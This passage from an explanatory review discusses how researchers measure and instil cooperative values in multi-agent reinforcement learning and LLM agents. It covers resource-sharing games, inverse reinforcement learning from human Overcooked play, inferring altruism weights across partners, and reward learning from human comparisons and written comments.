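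The level also depends on how the agents learn. When training began with agents that had never met a partner, cooperation emerged at a somewhat higher s, though more slowly. Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in their own versions of the games. In Clean Up, agents again did best when they counted another agent's reward half as much as their own. In Open Harvest, agents needed full sharing to reach the study's standard of 95 per cent of the best result, although they came close when they counted others' rewards at three quarters, scoring 393 points against 420.

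These numbers matter when an experimenter tries to teach agents a value. Suppose training leads an agent to value another agent's apple a fifth as much as its own. In the seven-agent orchard, it would probably still over-harvest. An experimenter who checked only the state of the trees would conclude that the agent had learned no concern for others, when it had learned some, but too little to outweigh the gain from over-harvesting.

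### What baseline agents reveal

A score of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing what a careless agent and a competent one would score. The gridworld suite by Pihlakas uses two baseline agents, a random one to mark the low end of each scale and one with hand-written rules to mark the high end. The results show that such baselines can also reveal when the scale itself is faulty.

The worlds are tiny. Each map measures 7 by 7 squares, with a wall around the edge that leaves a 5 by 5 interior. A warm-up world, Food Unbounded, only checks that an agent can find and eat food. The eight main worlds then add one difficulty or several:

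- Danger Tiles and Predators contain hazards that the agent has to avoid.
- Food Homeostasis penalises an agent for eating too little or too much.
- Food Sustainability has food that never regrows once it is all gone.
- Three further worlds add a need for drink, then gold to collect, then gold and silver.
- Food Sharing has a single food tile for two agents, which never runs out.

Homeostasis means keeping something within a healthy range, as a body does with food and water. An agent built to get as much of everything as possible will do badly here, because extra food eventually hurts it. In Food Sharing, an agent earns points for eating and cooperation points for letting the other agent eat, and it loses points for hunger and for moving.

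Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. Each condition had 100 trials, and each trial trained an agent from scratch for about 1 million steps, then tested it for 100 episodes of 400 steps. One version of the experiment changed the layout between episodes, so the agents were tested on new maps, while the other kept the same layout throughout. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the trained agents. The scores for the other agents come from the version with changing layouts.

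| World | Random agent | Trained, changing layout | Trained, fixed layout | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 8.10 to 19.75 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 to −72.91 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 0.20 to 4.67 | 0.16 to 5.88 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food Sharing | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | −93.39 to −3.64 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

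In Food Homeostasis, the hand-written rules scored 8.20, so the task is possible, but every learner failed. When layouts changed, the learners scored about the same as the random agent even after a million training steps. In the warm-up world, DQN agents scored almost as well as the hand-written rules, so they could find food and must have failed at homeostasis for another reason. Most PPO and A2C agents did poorly even in the warm-up when the layout changed, so they may have failed at homeostasis simply because they could not navigate. In the worlds that add drink, gold and silver, every learner again had large negative scores, while the hand-written rules had positive ones.

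In Food Sustainability, the random agent beat every trained agent, even with a fixed layout. The hand-written agent, which should mark the top of the scale, scored only 0.64 because it uses the same code in every world, and that code pursues food regardless of how much will remain. A trained agent's score of 4.67 therefore cannot be interpreted as a degree of restraint. The suite also needs a baseline agent hand-written to wait for the food to grow. Its score would show how much an agent can gain by restraint and whether the random agent's 9.04 is close to the best possible result.

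In Food Sharing, some learners improved greatly, but only when the layout was fixed and they were tested on the map they had trained on. In that setting, the best PPO agents averaged −3.64 and the best DQN agents −5.50, far above the random agent but far below the hand-written rules, which scored 48.50. With changing layouts, no learner averaged better than −81.79. The learners therefore seem much more likely to have learned a routine for one particular map than a value of sharing.

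The language-model results are much weaker evidence. Pihlakas ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, only once per world, with one training episode and one test episode. It did better in Food Sharing than any trained agent, but we can't judge from a single run how reliable that result is, and we can't infer from these scores how models from 2026 would perform.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas mentions seeing DQN agents that did very well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. An experiment with five training runs has a 77 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run out of 20, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. With 100 runs, the chance falls below 1 per cent. A study of whether training reliably instils a value should therefore report the worst runs as well as the average.

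A greedy baseline helps show whether a model's score reflects restraint. *OpenSocialJax* includes a hand-written agent that eats apples as soon as it can. All eight language models in the study scored higher than this agent in the orchard, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol were clearly ahead. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken the other six models' scores as a sign of moderate restraint.

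### Inability and unwillingness

Suppose the agents strip the trees in a world that has a real temptation and a well-calibrated score. They may have put their own harvest first, or they may not have known how to keep the trees alive. Both explanations lead to the same bare orchard, but they call for different remedies.

Testing an agent alone can help separate selfishness from other causes of a group's poor performance. In the Commons Harvest experiment by Willis, Du and colleagues, a single agent collected more apples than seven agents did together, even after the seven had learned to cooperate. The learning algorithm can therefore discover sustainable picking. The group fell short partly because it lacked coordination. Once rewards were fully shared, all seven would have been better off if one had picked alone while the other six stood in an empty corner. A cooperative group's remaining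 shortfall does not necessarily mean that its agents are still selfish.

Researchers can also change only the incentive. In open Harvest, agents that Guo and colleagues trained on individual rewards earned 67 points, while agents trained with the same algorithm on a shared reward earned 420. The algorithm could evidently learn to do better, so the first group's failure came from its incentives. But this method can underestimate ability. In Clean Up, agents earned 970 points with a fully shared reward and up to 1,780 with a partially shared one. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and it can be rewarded for work that others do.

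A change that seems to affect only agents' motivation can also make the task easier to learn. Hughes and colleagues found that penalties for unequal rewards stopped helping when they arrived late, which suggests that the penalties had helped partly by giving agents an early signal of distant consequences.

Researchers can question language models directly. Piatti and colleagues gave their models four sets of 150 problems about the shared resources. The models had to predict how a stock would change, choose a sustainable harvest on their own, calculate the sustainable limit when told that everyone would harvest equally, and calculate it again without being told what the others would do. Models that did better on these tests also made the resource last longer. The link was strongest for choosing a sustainable harvest, where test scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival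 time. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time.

That strongest correlation is the hardest to interpret, because choosing a harvest takes both skill and willingness. A model could understand the lake perfectly and still fail this test by taking too many fish. The two calculation tests are easier to interpret, since a greedy model gains nothing by getting the sum wrong, and they still accounted for 76 and 82 per cent of the variation. But stronger models tend to do better at many things, so these correlations do not prove that poor arithmetic caused the collapses.

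Newer models can fail even when they have the relevant facts. The prompt in *OpenSocialJax* states explicitly that a patch stripped of all its apples will never recover, yet every team emptied the orchard in every trial. The agents also had to learn which colours and stages of ripeness gave the highest payoffs. By the last trial, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each knew 76 per cent of these payoffs, but Claude picked 72 per cent of its apples at the best stage and DeepSeek only 37 per cent. DeepSeek usually picked too early, which lowered its own score. That may have been poor planning or a reasonable response to rivals who would otherwise have taken the apple first.

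The agents' notes suggest that their expectations about other agents affect their behaviour. After one trial, a Claude agent wrote that it should never take the last three apples in a patch. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile, and one wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model. These agents understood regrowth and had at first tried to allow for it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their later behaviour. Greed could explain it, but so could fear of being exploited. An experimenter could separate the two by placing such an agent among partners that reliably leave apples on the trees, and giving it enough trials to learn that they do.

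## Learning values from what people do

Once researchers know that a task poses a real conflict, they still need a way to give the agents a value. One option is to have people face the same conflict and let the agents learn from what those people do. This avoids having to define generosity or restraint in advance, but it requires inferring people's aims from a record of their actions, and different aims can lead to the same actions.

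### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the inverse method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and shows that economists had independently arrived at much the same mathematics for inferring preferences from choices. The method appeals to AI researchers because some goals, such as scrambling an egg, are easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward.

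An agent could also copy people by learning which action they take in each situation. That works as long as the situations stay the same. If the layout changes, an agent that has inferred the right reward can still work out what to do.

The researcher first chooses features, which are numbers that describe the situation. In a shared kitchen, f₁ could be 1 when there is an onion in the cook's own pot and 0 otherwise, and f₂ could be 1 when the other cook has an onion. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

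r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

The researcher wants to find the weights. A cook with w₂ = 0 does not care whether the other cook has an onion, and a cook with a positive w₂ wants the other to have one.

The next step connects rewards to actions. For any set of weights, a computer can calculate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that a person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. People don't always take the best action, so the method assumes only that they choose better actions more often. The usual form of this assumption is the Boltzmann formula:

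P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions available in that state, and σ sets how consistent people are. They nearly always take the best action when σ is close to zero, and choose almost at random when it is very large. Suppose a cook can cook an onion or give it away. Under the formula, the chance of giving is 27 per cent if giving is worth σ less than cooking, and 12 per cent if it is worth 2σ less.

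Finally, the researcher looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the rule for a common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each weight changes in proportion to the gap between how often its feature occurs in the record and how often it would occur under the current weights. If the other cook has an onion in 16 per cent of the recorded time steps but would have one in only 10 per cent under the current weights, w₂ goes up. The computer then recalculates the behaviour with the new weights and repeats the comparison until the frequencies match.

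Researchers can then use the inferred reward to train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. This can fail if they infer the wrong reward, or if the agent learns the wrong goal from the right one, as the tree-chopping agent did.

The method can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But route planning mainly requires predicting which road people would take, whereas claiming that an agent has learned altruism from people also requires knowing why those people helped.

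### Two kitchens and a costly gift

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether agents can learn a group's level of generosity from its behaviour. They ran their experiment at the University of Washington in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks prepare meals against the clock.

The screen shows two kitchens side by side, with one cook in each. A cook earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, fetching a bowl, filling it with soup and delivering it. The cooks have separate scores. The onions are close to the stove in the left kitchen and much further away in the right one. The left cook can help the right cook by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

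Each participant played three 60-second rounds with a partner who, unknown to them, was a bot. In rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easy kitchen, and the bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they swapped sides, and the bot left onions on the bridge for a random half of the participants but never for the other half.

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States through online platforms, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had led them to expect more sharing from the Latino group. In round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions (SD 0.28) for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14 (SD 0.21). The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the averages are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap heavily.

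Participants whom the bot helped in round 2 gave about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as they had in round 1, while those it did not help gave about as many as before. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in round 1.

Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants but only 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and men gave more than women in round 1. This gender effect was twice as large as the overall difference between the cultural groups. After controlling for gender, age and political orientation, the researchers still found significantly more sharing among Latino participants. However, they trained the agents on each group's unadjusted records, so some of what an agent learned from the White participants may reflect the larger share of women in that group.

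### What the agents learned

The researchers trained the agents only on the parts of round 1 in which a participant was carrying an onion, from picking it up to dropping it on the bridge or in the pot. They had 2,958 such recordings, and 476 of them (16 per cent) ended at the bridge. They made one training set from the Latino participants' recordings and another from the White participants'. For comparison, they also trained a fully altruistic agent on a set containing only gifts and a non-altruistic agent on a set containing none.

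Eighteen numbers described each moment of the game. They included the cook's position relative to the stove and the bridge, whether there was an onion on the bridge, whether there were onions in the pot, and whether the other cook had an onion. A small neural network, instead of the weighted sum, turned these numbers into a reward. The researchers adjusted the network until an agent trained on its rewards played much as the people had.

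They then estimated how much particular features contributed to each group's reward function. Onions in the pot had a high value in both. With that value set to 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

To sum up each reward function in a single number, the researchers defined the Sharing Ratio. They took one kind of path that ends with an onion on the bridge and another that ends with an onion in the cook's own pot, and calculated the average reward along each:

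ART(τ, r) = (1/n) · Σ norm(r(t))

Sharing Ratio = ART(sharing path, r) / ART(cooking path, r)

Here τ is a path of n time steps, r is the learned reward function, and norm rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1. If the average is 0.3 on the sharing path and 0.6 on the cooking path, the ratio is 0.5. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the agent trained on Latino participants, the agent trained on White participants, and the non-altruistic agent.

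This ratio compares learned rewards and does not count acts. If the two paths were equally long and nothing that happened afterwards mattered, an agent that always took the path with more reward would cook every onion whether the ratio was 0.5 or 0.9.

The Sharing Ratio can also change when the behaviour does not. Suppose the reward function adds a bonus when the cook steps up to the bridge and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when the cook steps away. Over a long game the two cancel out, so the agent has no reason to act differently. But the sharing path ends at the bridge, after the bonus but before the subtraction, so the ratio would usually rise.

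The University of Washington announced that the agent trained on Latino data "gave away more onions than the other agent". For the kitchen game, the paper reports only Sharing Ratios and two example paths, one in which the Latino-trained agent shares an onion and one in which the White-trained agent cooks it. A count of onions given away over many games would be much better evidence.

### Does the generosity carry over?

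The researchers applied the reward functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, about as many in one, and more in the other two. The function learned from Latino participants had the higher Sharing Ratio in all six.

The setup nearly guarantees that result. Every layout has onions, a bridge, a pot and the same reward function, so a function that assigns more value when the other cook has an onion in one kitchen will generally do so in the next. A stronger test would run the agents in the new kitchens and count their gifts, especially in the two layouts where helping requires a large sacrifice.

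The second test replaced onions with money. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. At each of 100 time steps, each agent pays 1 unit in expenses or, with 20 per cent probability, 2 units. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2. The first agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit. Its salary averages about 1.3 units a step and its expenses 1.2, so it risks running out if it gives much. The poorer agent has the same expenses but receives only about a quarter of a unit a step.

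The first agent earned reward according to the values below, with a penalty of 1 whenever its own balance fell to zero.

| Agent | Reward for having money | Reward when the other has money |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Trained on Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

The agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often than the one with the White participants' values. Agents tended to donate more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The pattern held when the researchers doubled the length of the game or changed the odds of a large expense.

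Oliveira and colleagues call this generalisation to a new context, but they linked onions to money by hand, mapping "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". The kitchen game also had a feature for the agent itself holding an onion, which seems at least as close to "I have the resource" as "onions in pot" is. Using that feature instead could have changed the results in the table.

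Each agent then learned the donation game from scratch over 100,000 practice games. Unsurprisingly, an agent donates more when it earns 0.27 for keeping the other solvent than when it earns 0.08. The experiment shows that researchers can reuse inferred values in a new task if they translate the values to that task themselves, a condition that Oliveira and colleagues state openly. It gives no evidence that an agent can recognise when an unfamiliar situation calls for generosity.

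The study also represents each culture by the average behaviour of people who chose the same label on a questionnaire. Each agent learned one of these averages, which may describe hardly anyone in the group. If a quarter of a group gave one onion per soup and everyone else gave none, the group would average 0.25, close to the Latino figure, even though nobody in it gave that amount.

Oliveira and colleagues list further limits. They measured what participants did, not what they believed or intended. They studied only two groups and one kind of help, in a game that offered a single clear way to be generous. The stakes were low because pay did not depend on the number of soups. Participants lost points but no money when they made a gift, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

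The researchers also did not have people play the donation game. If Latino and White participants did not differ in that game the way the agents did, the agents would be culturally misaligned by the researchers' own standard. As a reason to take this possibility seriously, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. They also warn that agents could learn a group's prejudices the same way they learn its generosity.

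*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) reports that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, intends the work only as an initial "proof of concept". His colleague Rajesh Rao told the University of Washington that he expected the approach to scale with larger and more varied datasets. More participants would make the averages more reliable but would not reveal why people gave onions away, because different motives can produce the same number of gifts.

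### Why altruism is hard to read from behaviour

Take two cooks, Ana in the easy kitchen and Ben in the hard one. Suppose that Ana's reward is her own welfare plus a weight λ times Ben's welfare. Giving Ben an onion costs Ana an amount c of her own welfare, which depends on how much she likes making soup, and brings Ben an amount b. For Ana, giving is therefore worth λb − c more than cooking, or less if the number is negative. With σ = 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes

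P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − λb))

Suppose Ben gains 2 from an onion, and Ana gives him 27 per cent of hers. Then 2λ − c must equal −1. This equation has two unknowns, and each row of the table gives one solution. The last column gives the chance that Ana would share with a third cook, Chloe, who has a shorter walk to her onions and gains only 1 from a gift.

| Cost to Ana (c) | Weight on the other cook (λ) | Gives to Ben | Gives to Chloe |
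|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 12% |

In the top row, Ana loses nothing by giving but would prefer Ben to do badly. In the second, she is indifferent to him and gives onions away only because she doesn't always take the better option. In the bottom row, she cares about Ben as much as about herself but hates to give up a soup. Watching Ana and Ben play another thousand games in the same kitchen would measure the 27 per cent more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row is right. If Ben's gain is unknown too, there are even more solutions, since a weight of 0.5 on a gain of 2 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a gain of 1.

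The Overcooked study has the same ambiguity. Latino participants may have cared more about the other cook, or they may have cared less about their own score, which earned them no money. Either could explain a value of 0.27 rather than 0.08, because the values are measured relative to an onion in one's own pot, which is set at 1. The groups may also have differed in how readily they respond to any request, or in how much they thought an onion would help.

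Altruism is one case of a general problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes inverse reinforcement learning as inherently ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, a researcher can always take the logarithm of the probability that a person chooses each action and call the result that person's reward. The Boltzmann formula then reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the researcher has learned nothing about what the person wants.

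Reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another, so changing the environment can help eliminate the wrong ones. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments can determine their reward up to a constant, provided actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

### Observing the same agents with different partners

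For an agent in a group, a new partner can serve as a new environment. The four explanations of Ana's behaviour all predict the same number of gifts to Ben but different numbers to Chloe. If Ana gives Chloe 18 per cent of her onions, then λ − c = −1.5. Combined with 2λ − c = −1, the only solution is a weight λ of 0.5 and a cost c of 2.

The calculation assumes that Ana puts the same weight on everyone. Suppose she really has a cost of 2, a weight of 0.5 on Ben and no concern for Chloe. She would give Chloe 12 per cent of her onions, and the researcher would pick the bottom row and conclude that Ana values other people's welfare as much as her own. The researcher also has to know how much Ben and Chloe gain from an onion, which usually means inferring their tastes from their behaviour as well.

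Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, agent *i* in a group of n has the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself and the sum runs over the other members of the group. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent with a negative λ gains when others lose. Designers sometimes write a weight like this into an agent's reward, but here the aim is to discover a weight that is already there.

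Villin and Dimitrakakis show that observing a single group leaves the agents' tastes ambiguous even if the observer knows all the weights. If each agent appears in two groups with different enough partners, the observer can determine every weight exactly and every agent's tastes up to a constant that doesn't affect what the agent prefers. Three cooks who work in pairs can be enough, because the three possible pairs give each cook two different partners. The partners count as different enough only if they change what follows from the agent's own actions, so a second partner who behaves exactly like the first adds no information.

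The proof rules out every way a wrong weight could go undetected. If an observer overestimates how much Ana cares about others, a matching error about her tastes could cancel out the mistake in one group. But cancelling it in a group whose members want different things would take a different error, and Ana has only one set of tastes. Errors about the other agents' tastes can't cancel it out for a similar reason, since those agents also appear in two groups.

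The theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how the agents behave, but real records are limited, so Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two ways to estimate tastes and weights from data. The direct method assumes that each agent responds to the others according to the Boltzmann formula and searches for the rewards that best explain the record. The two-step method first estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards under which that behaviour would be nearly optimal.

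They tested both on simulated agents whose true weights they knew but hid from the algorithms. One set of randomly generated games had three players, 512 states and a pool of four agents. Each method received the same amount of data, either from one group of three or spread over all four possible groups. The errors below are scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1. The researchers also adapted two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to this reward model, but used them with only one group.

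| Method | Error in weights, one group | Error in weights, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, best version | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Direct | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| MAMQL | 0.855 | – |
| MAAIRL | 3.313 | – |

Changing partners reduced the two-step method's error by more than 90%. The direct method did surprisingly well with a single group, probably because its starting assumptions about likely rewards ruled out many of the rival explanations. It was less reliable in four-player games, and in three-player games it took about 16 times as long as the two-step method.

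Villin and Dimitrakakis also built a small version of Overcooked in which two of three simulated cooks work each shift. One cook wanted to deliver soups, one to cook them and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with weights between −0.25 and 0. The two-step method's error in the weights was 0.008 with data from all three pairs, and 0.076 with the same amount of data from one pair.

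The researchers then replaced one cook with an AI partner that used the inferred tastes, and chose how much weight it gave the remaining cook's welfare. When the tastes were inferred from all three pairs, this partner had almost exactly the same effect on the cook's welfare as one that knew the true tastes, whether it was set to be hostile or kind. It could act kindly even though none of the recorded cooks did. With tastes inferred by MAMQL, raising the weight did not make the remaining cook better off and sometimes left them worse off, so an agent that gives somebody's welfare a large weight can do harm if it is wrong about what that person wants.

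Values will be harder to infer from people than from these simulated cooks, who followed the assumed formula, knew each other's tastes and had fixed weights. Participants in the study by Oliveira and colleagues doubled their giving after a bot had helped them, which a fixed weight cannot easily explain. Even with simulated agents, the methods struggled when behaviour was almost random or almost perfect. Perfect choices show which action is best but not how much better it is than the alternatives. Estimates of altruism also depended more on the algorithm's settings than estimates of tastes did.

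Still, a follow-up to the University of Washington experiment could easily use the same idea. In round 1, every participant had a partner who needed onions equally badly. If each participant also played with a bot whose kitchen was as convenient as their own, the researchers could check whether people gave fewer onions when an onion did less good. Paying participants for each soup would help show how much their own score mattered to them. Someone who gave just as many onions to a bot that had no use for them would probably be responding to the request or enjoying the gesture. An agent trained on that person's record should not count as having learned concern for others.

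## Learning values from what people say

A cook who gives away an onion may care about the other cook, dislike making soup, or be responding to a request. Asking people to judge outcomes avoids some of this ambiguity, because the researcher chooses which outcomes they compare. People can also judge a harvest they wouldn't know how to achieve themselves. But their answers depend on what they are shown, and someone has to convert each answer into a form an agent can use.

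| Feedback | What the person sees | What it becomes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two recordings of the agents | A reward that is higher for the preferred recording | Usually the group as a whole |
| Written comment | Video of the agents during training | An extra term in the reward | The agents the comment is about |
| Vote | Two sets of rules, after playing under both | A count of votes | The AI that sets the rules |
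| Chosen principle | Two principles and their likely results | An instruction, with no number | An AI assistant |

### Comparing two episodes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers also use to train chatbots, usually starts with comparisons. A person watches two episodes, A and B, and picks the better one. The researcher assumes that the person gives some reward to everything that happens in an episode, adds these rewards up, and tends to prefer the episode with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns the two totals into a probability:

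P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the totals R_A and R_B are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's total is higher by 1, the person picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 5, 99 per cent of the time. The researcher then fits a reward model, a function that assigns a reward to each moment, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Agents can train on this function as they would on any other reward.

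The GovSim fishery has two extremes. In a restrained episode, all five agents take 10 tons a month for a year. In a greedy one, each takes 20 tons in the first month, which empties the lake. If a judge, Maya, cares only about how much fish is caught and values each ton at 0.01, the restrained group's 600 tons are worth 6 to her and the greedy group's 100 tons are worth 1. She then picks the restrained episode 99 per cent of the time.

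Now suppose Maya sees only the first month, in which the restrained group catches 50 tons and the greedy group 100. The totals are then 0.5 and 1, and she picks the greedy clip 62 per cent of the time. Her values are the same as before, but the clips end before over-fishing has harmed anyone.

The damage depends on which weights the reward model learns from Maya's choices. Suppose it has two, u for each ton caught and v for each ton left in the lake after the harvest. In the first-month clips, every extra ton caught is a ton not left, so her choices show only that u − v = 0.01. The correct weights are u = 0.01 and v = 0, but u = 0 and v = −0.01 fit just as well, and they describe somebody who dislikes fish in the lake. Agents that received the first reward as a group and planned far enough ahead would conserve fish to protect later catches, whereas with the second reward they would empty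 the lake at once.

A judge who understands regrowth can cause the opposite error. If Maya watches the first month and imagines the rest of the year, she will pick the restrained clip 99 per cent of the time. The formula accounts for this preference using only what is in the clip, so a ton left in the lake is assigned a value 0.1 higher than a ton caught. Agents trained on that reward would stop fishing.

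Showing Maya the full year as well as the clip solves the problem, provided she judges each recording only by what it contains. Over the year, the restrained group catches 500 tons more, and the amounts it leaves each month add up to 600 tons more. Her choices between the full-year recordings therefore give 500u + 600v = 5. The only solution that also satisfies u − v = 0.01 is u = 0.01 and v = 0.

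### Dividing a judgment among the agents

A person who compares two recordings of a group makes a single judgment about all of its members. Suppose that in one recording four agents each take 10 tons of fish and the fifth takes 20, and the person prefers the other recording, in which all five take 10. If every agent receives the same lower reward for the first recording, training penalises the four restrained agents for what the fifth did.

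Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, developed a method that learns how to divide the judgment. It does not fit a separate reward model. Instead, it works with Q(s, a), as inverse reinforcement learning does, except that *a* is now the joint action of the whole group. It also uses V(s), the value of being in state *s* before anyone has acted. The reward for a single step is then

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

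where s′ is the next state, or an average over the possible next states if chance plays a part. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula allows the computer to fit Q directly to the judgments. The method builds the group's Q from one smaller function per agent:

Q(s, a) = w₁q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + wₙqₙ(oₙ, aₙ) + b

Each qᵢ depends only on what agent *i* observes and does. The weights are never negative and change with the overall situation. In the fishery, the fifth agent's function could assign a low value to taking 20 tons if the recordings include enough episodes in which different agents over-fished.

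Each agent then learns its policy by imitating its own recorded actions, with each action weighted in proportion to exp((Q − V)/β), where β controls how strongly the method favours actions that went with good group results. An action where Q exceeds V by 0.7β counts about twice as much as one where they are equal. An agent will therefore rarely imitate taking 20 tons if that usually went with poor results for the group. Training uses what all the agents saw, but afterwards each agent can act on its own observations.

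Bui and colleagues write that no human-labelled dataset existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so none of the preference labels in their experiments came from people. They produced labels either with a rule that preferred recordings from a higher-quality dataset or by having GPT-4o compare descriptions of the recordings. The tasks were battles in the video game StarCraft II, with 2,000 labelled pairs each, and controlling simulated robots, with 1,000.

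The results suggest that the agents should be trained together on each judgment. In one battle of ten units against eleven, O-MAPL won 30.7 per cent of games with the rule's labels, while a version that trained each agent separately won 12.5 per cent. Learning the weights mattered less. O-MAPL beat a version with every weight fixed at 1 in 16 of 19 StarCraft tasks, but its average advantage across all 19 was only 2.6 percentage points. GPT-4o's labels led to more wins than the rule's in 18 of the 19 tasks.

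However, all the agents in a StarCraft team want to win the same battle. Bui and colleagues say that settings that mix cooperation with competition would need different methods, and a fishery where each agent keeps its own catch is one of those settings. Fairness may also be hard to represent as a sum of separate contributions, because it depends on how the agents' catches compare. The changing weights might capture some of this, but winning battles does not test whether they do.

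### Written comments

A comment can identify the agent at fault and what it should do differently. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used comments to train three cooks in a version of Overcooked. The cooks have to fetch vegetables, chop them, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad, and nearly all the reward comes from delivering the right salad. An untrained team rarely does this, so it gets little reward to learn from.

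Training pauses after every 5,000 games, and a person watches recordings of the cooks and writes down what they should change. This happens at most five times. GPT-4o then works out which cook each comment is about and fills in one of several reward templates. For example, "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes

r = −(distance between the red chef and the onion)

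Only the red chef receives this reward. The chef loses 4 points for every step it spends four squares away from the onion, and nothing while holding it. The formula captures only part of what the person meant, since the chef scores just as well by keeping the onion as by handing it over for chopping. The rest has to come from the original reward for delivering salads, which still applies.

Each cook trains on a weighted sum of the original reward and the terms derived from comments. Older comments gradually lose weight. The newest comment gains weight if the cook then does better on the original reward. Otherwise it loses weight, possibly until it has no influence.

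Wang and colleagues tested parts of the method in a divided kitchen, where the cooks had to make a salad from three vegetables.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments at the start only | 43.1 |
| Repeated comments turned directly into rewards | 45.3 |
| Comments sorted by GPT-4o, without adjusting weights | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |

The same learning algorithm without comments reached 27.4 by the end of training. In a separate comparison, the full method had already reached 164.8 after 40 per cent of training. The paper does not explain why this is so much higher than the 102.7 in the table, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The method also won more often than standard algorithms in a simulated five-a-side football game, where comments encouraged players to run into space. The paper does not report how many people wrote the comments.

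The researchers also simulated poor feedback. In one example, the cooks had coordinated badly, but the comment praised them for completing two salads and said there was "Nothing to improve". With comments like this, the team scored slightly below the standard algorithm. Wang and colleagues also prove that bad comments can reduce performance only by a limited amount, if training works well and the measured changes in performance are accurate. But praising a bad performance is a fairly mild test compared with telling the cooks to do something harmful.

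The protection against poor feedback creates a problem for teaching values. The method counts a comment as good if it raises the original reward, so it can discard a comment that asks an agent to sacrifice reward. In the first payoff table, the two harvesters score 1 point each when both strip the trees. If a person tells both of them to hold back, each one's score rises to 3 and the comment gains weight. If the person tells only A, then A's score falls from 1 to 0 and the comment loses weight. A request for restraint would therefore keep its weight only where restraint raises the agent's own score, and a selfish agent would learn restraint there too.

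### Votes on the rules

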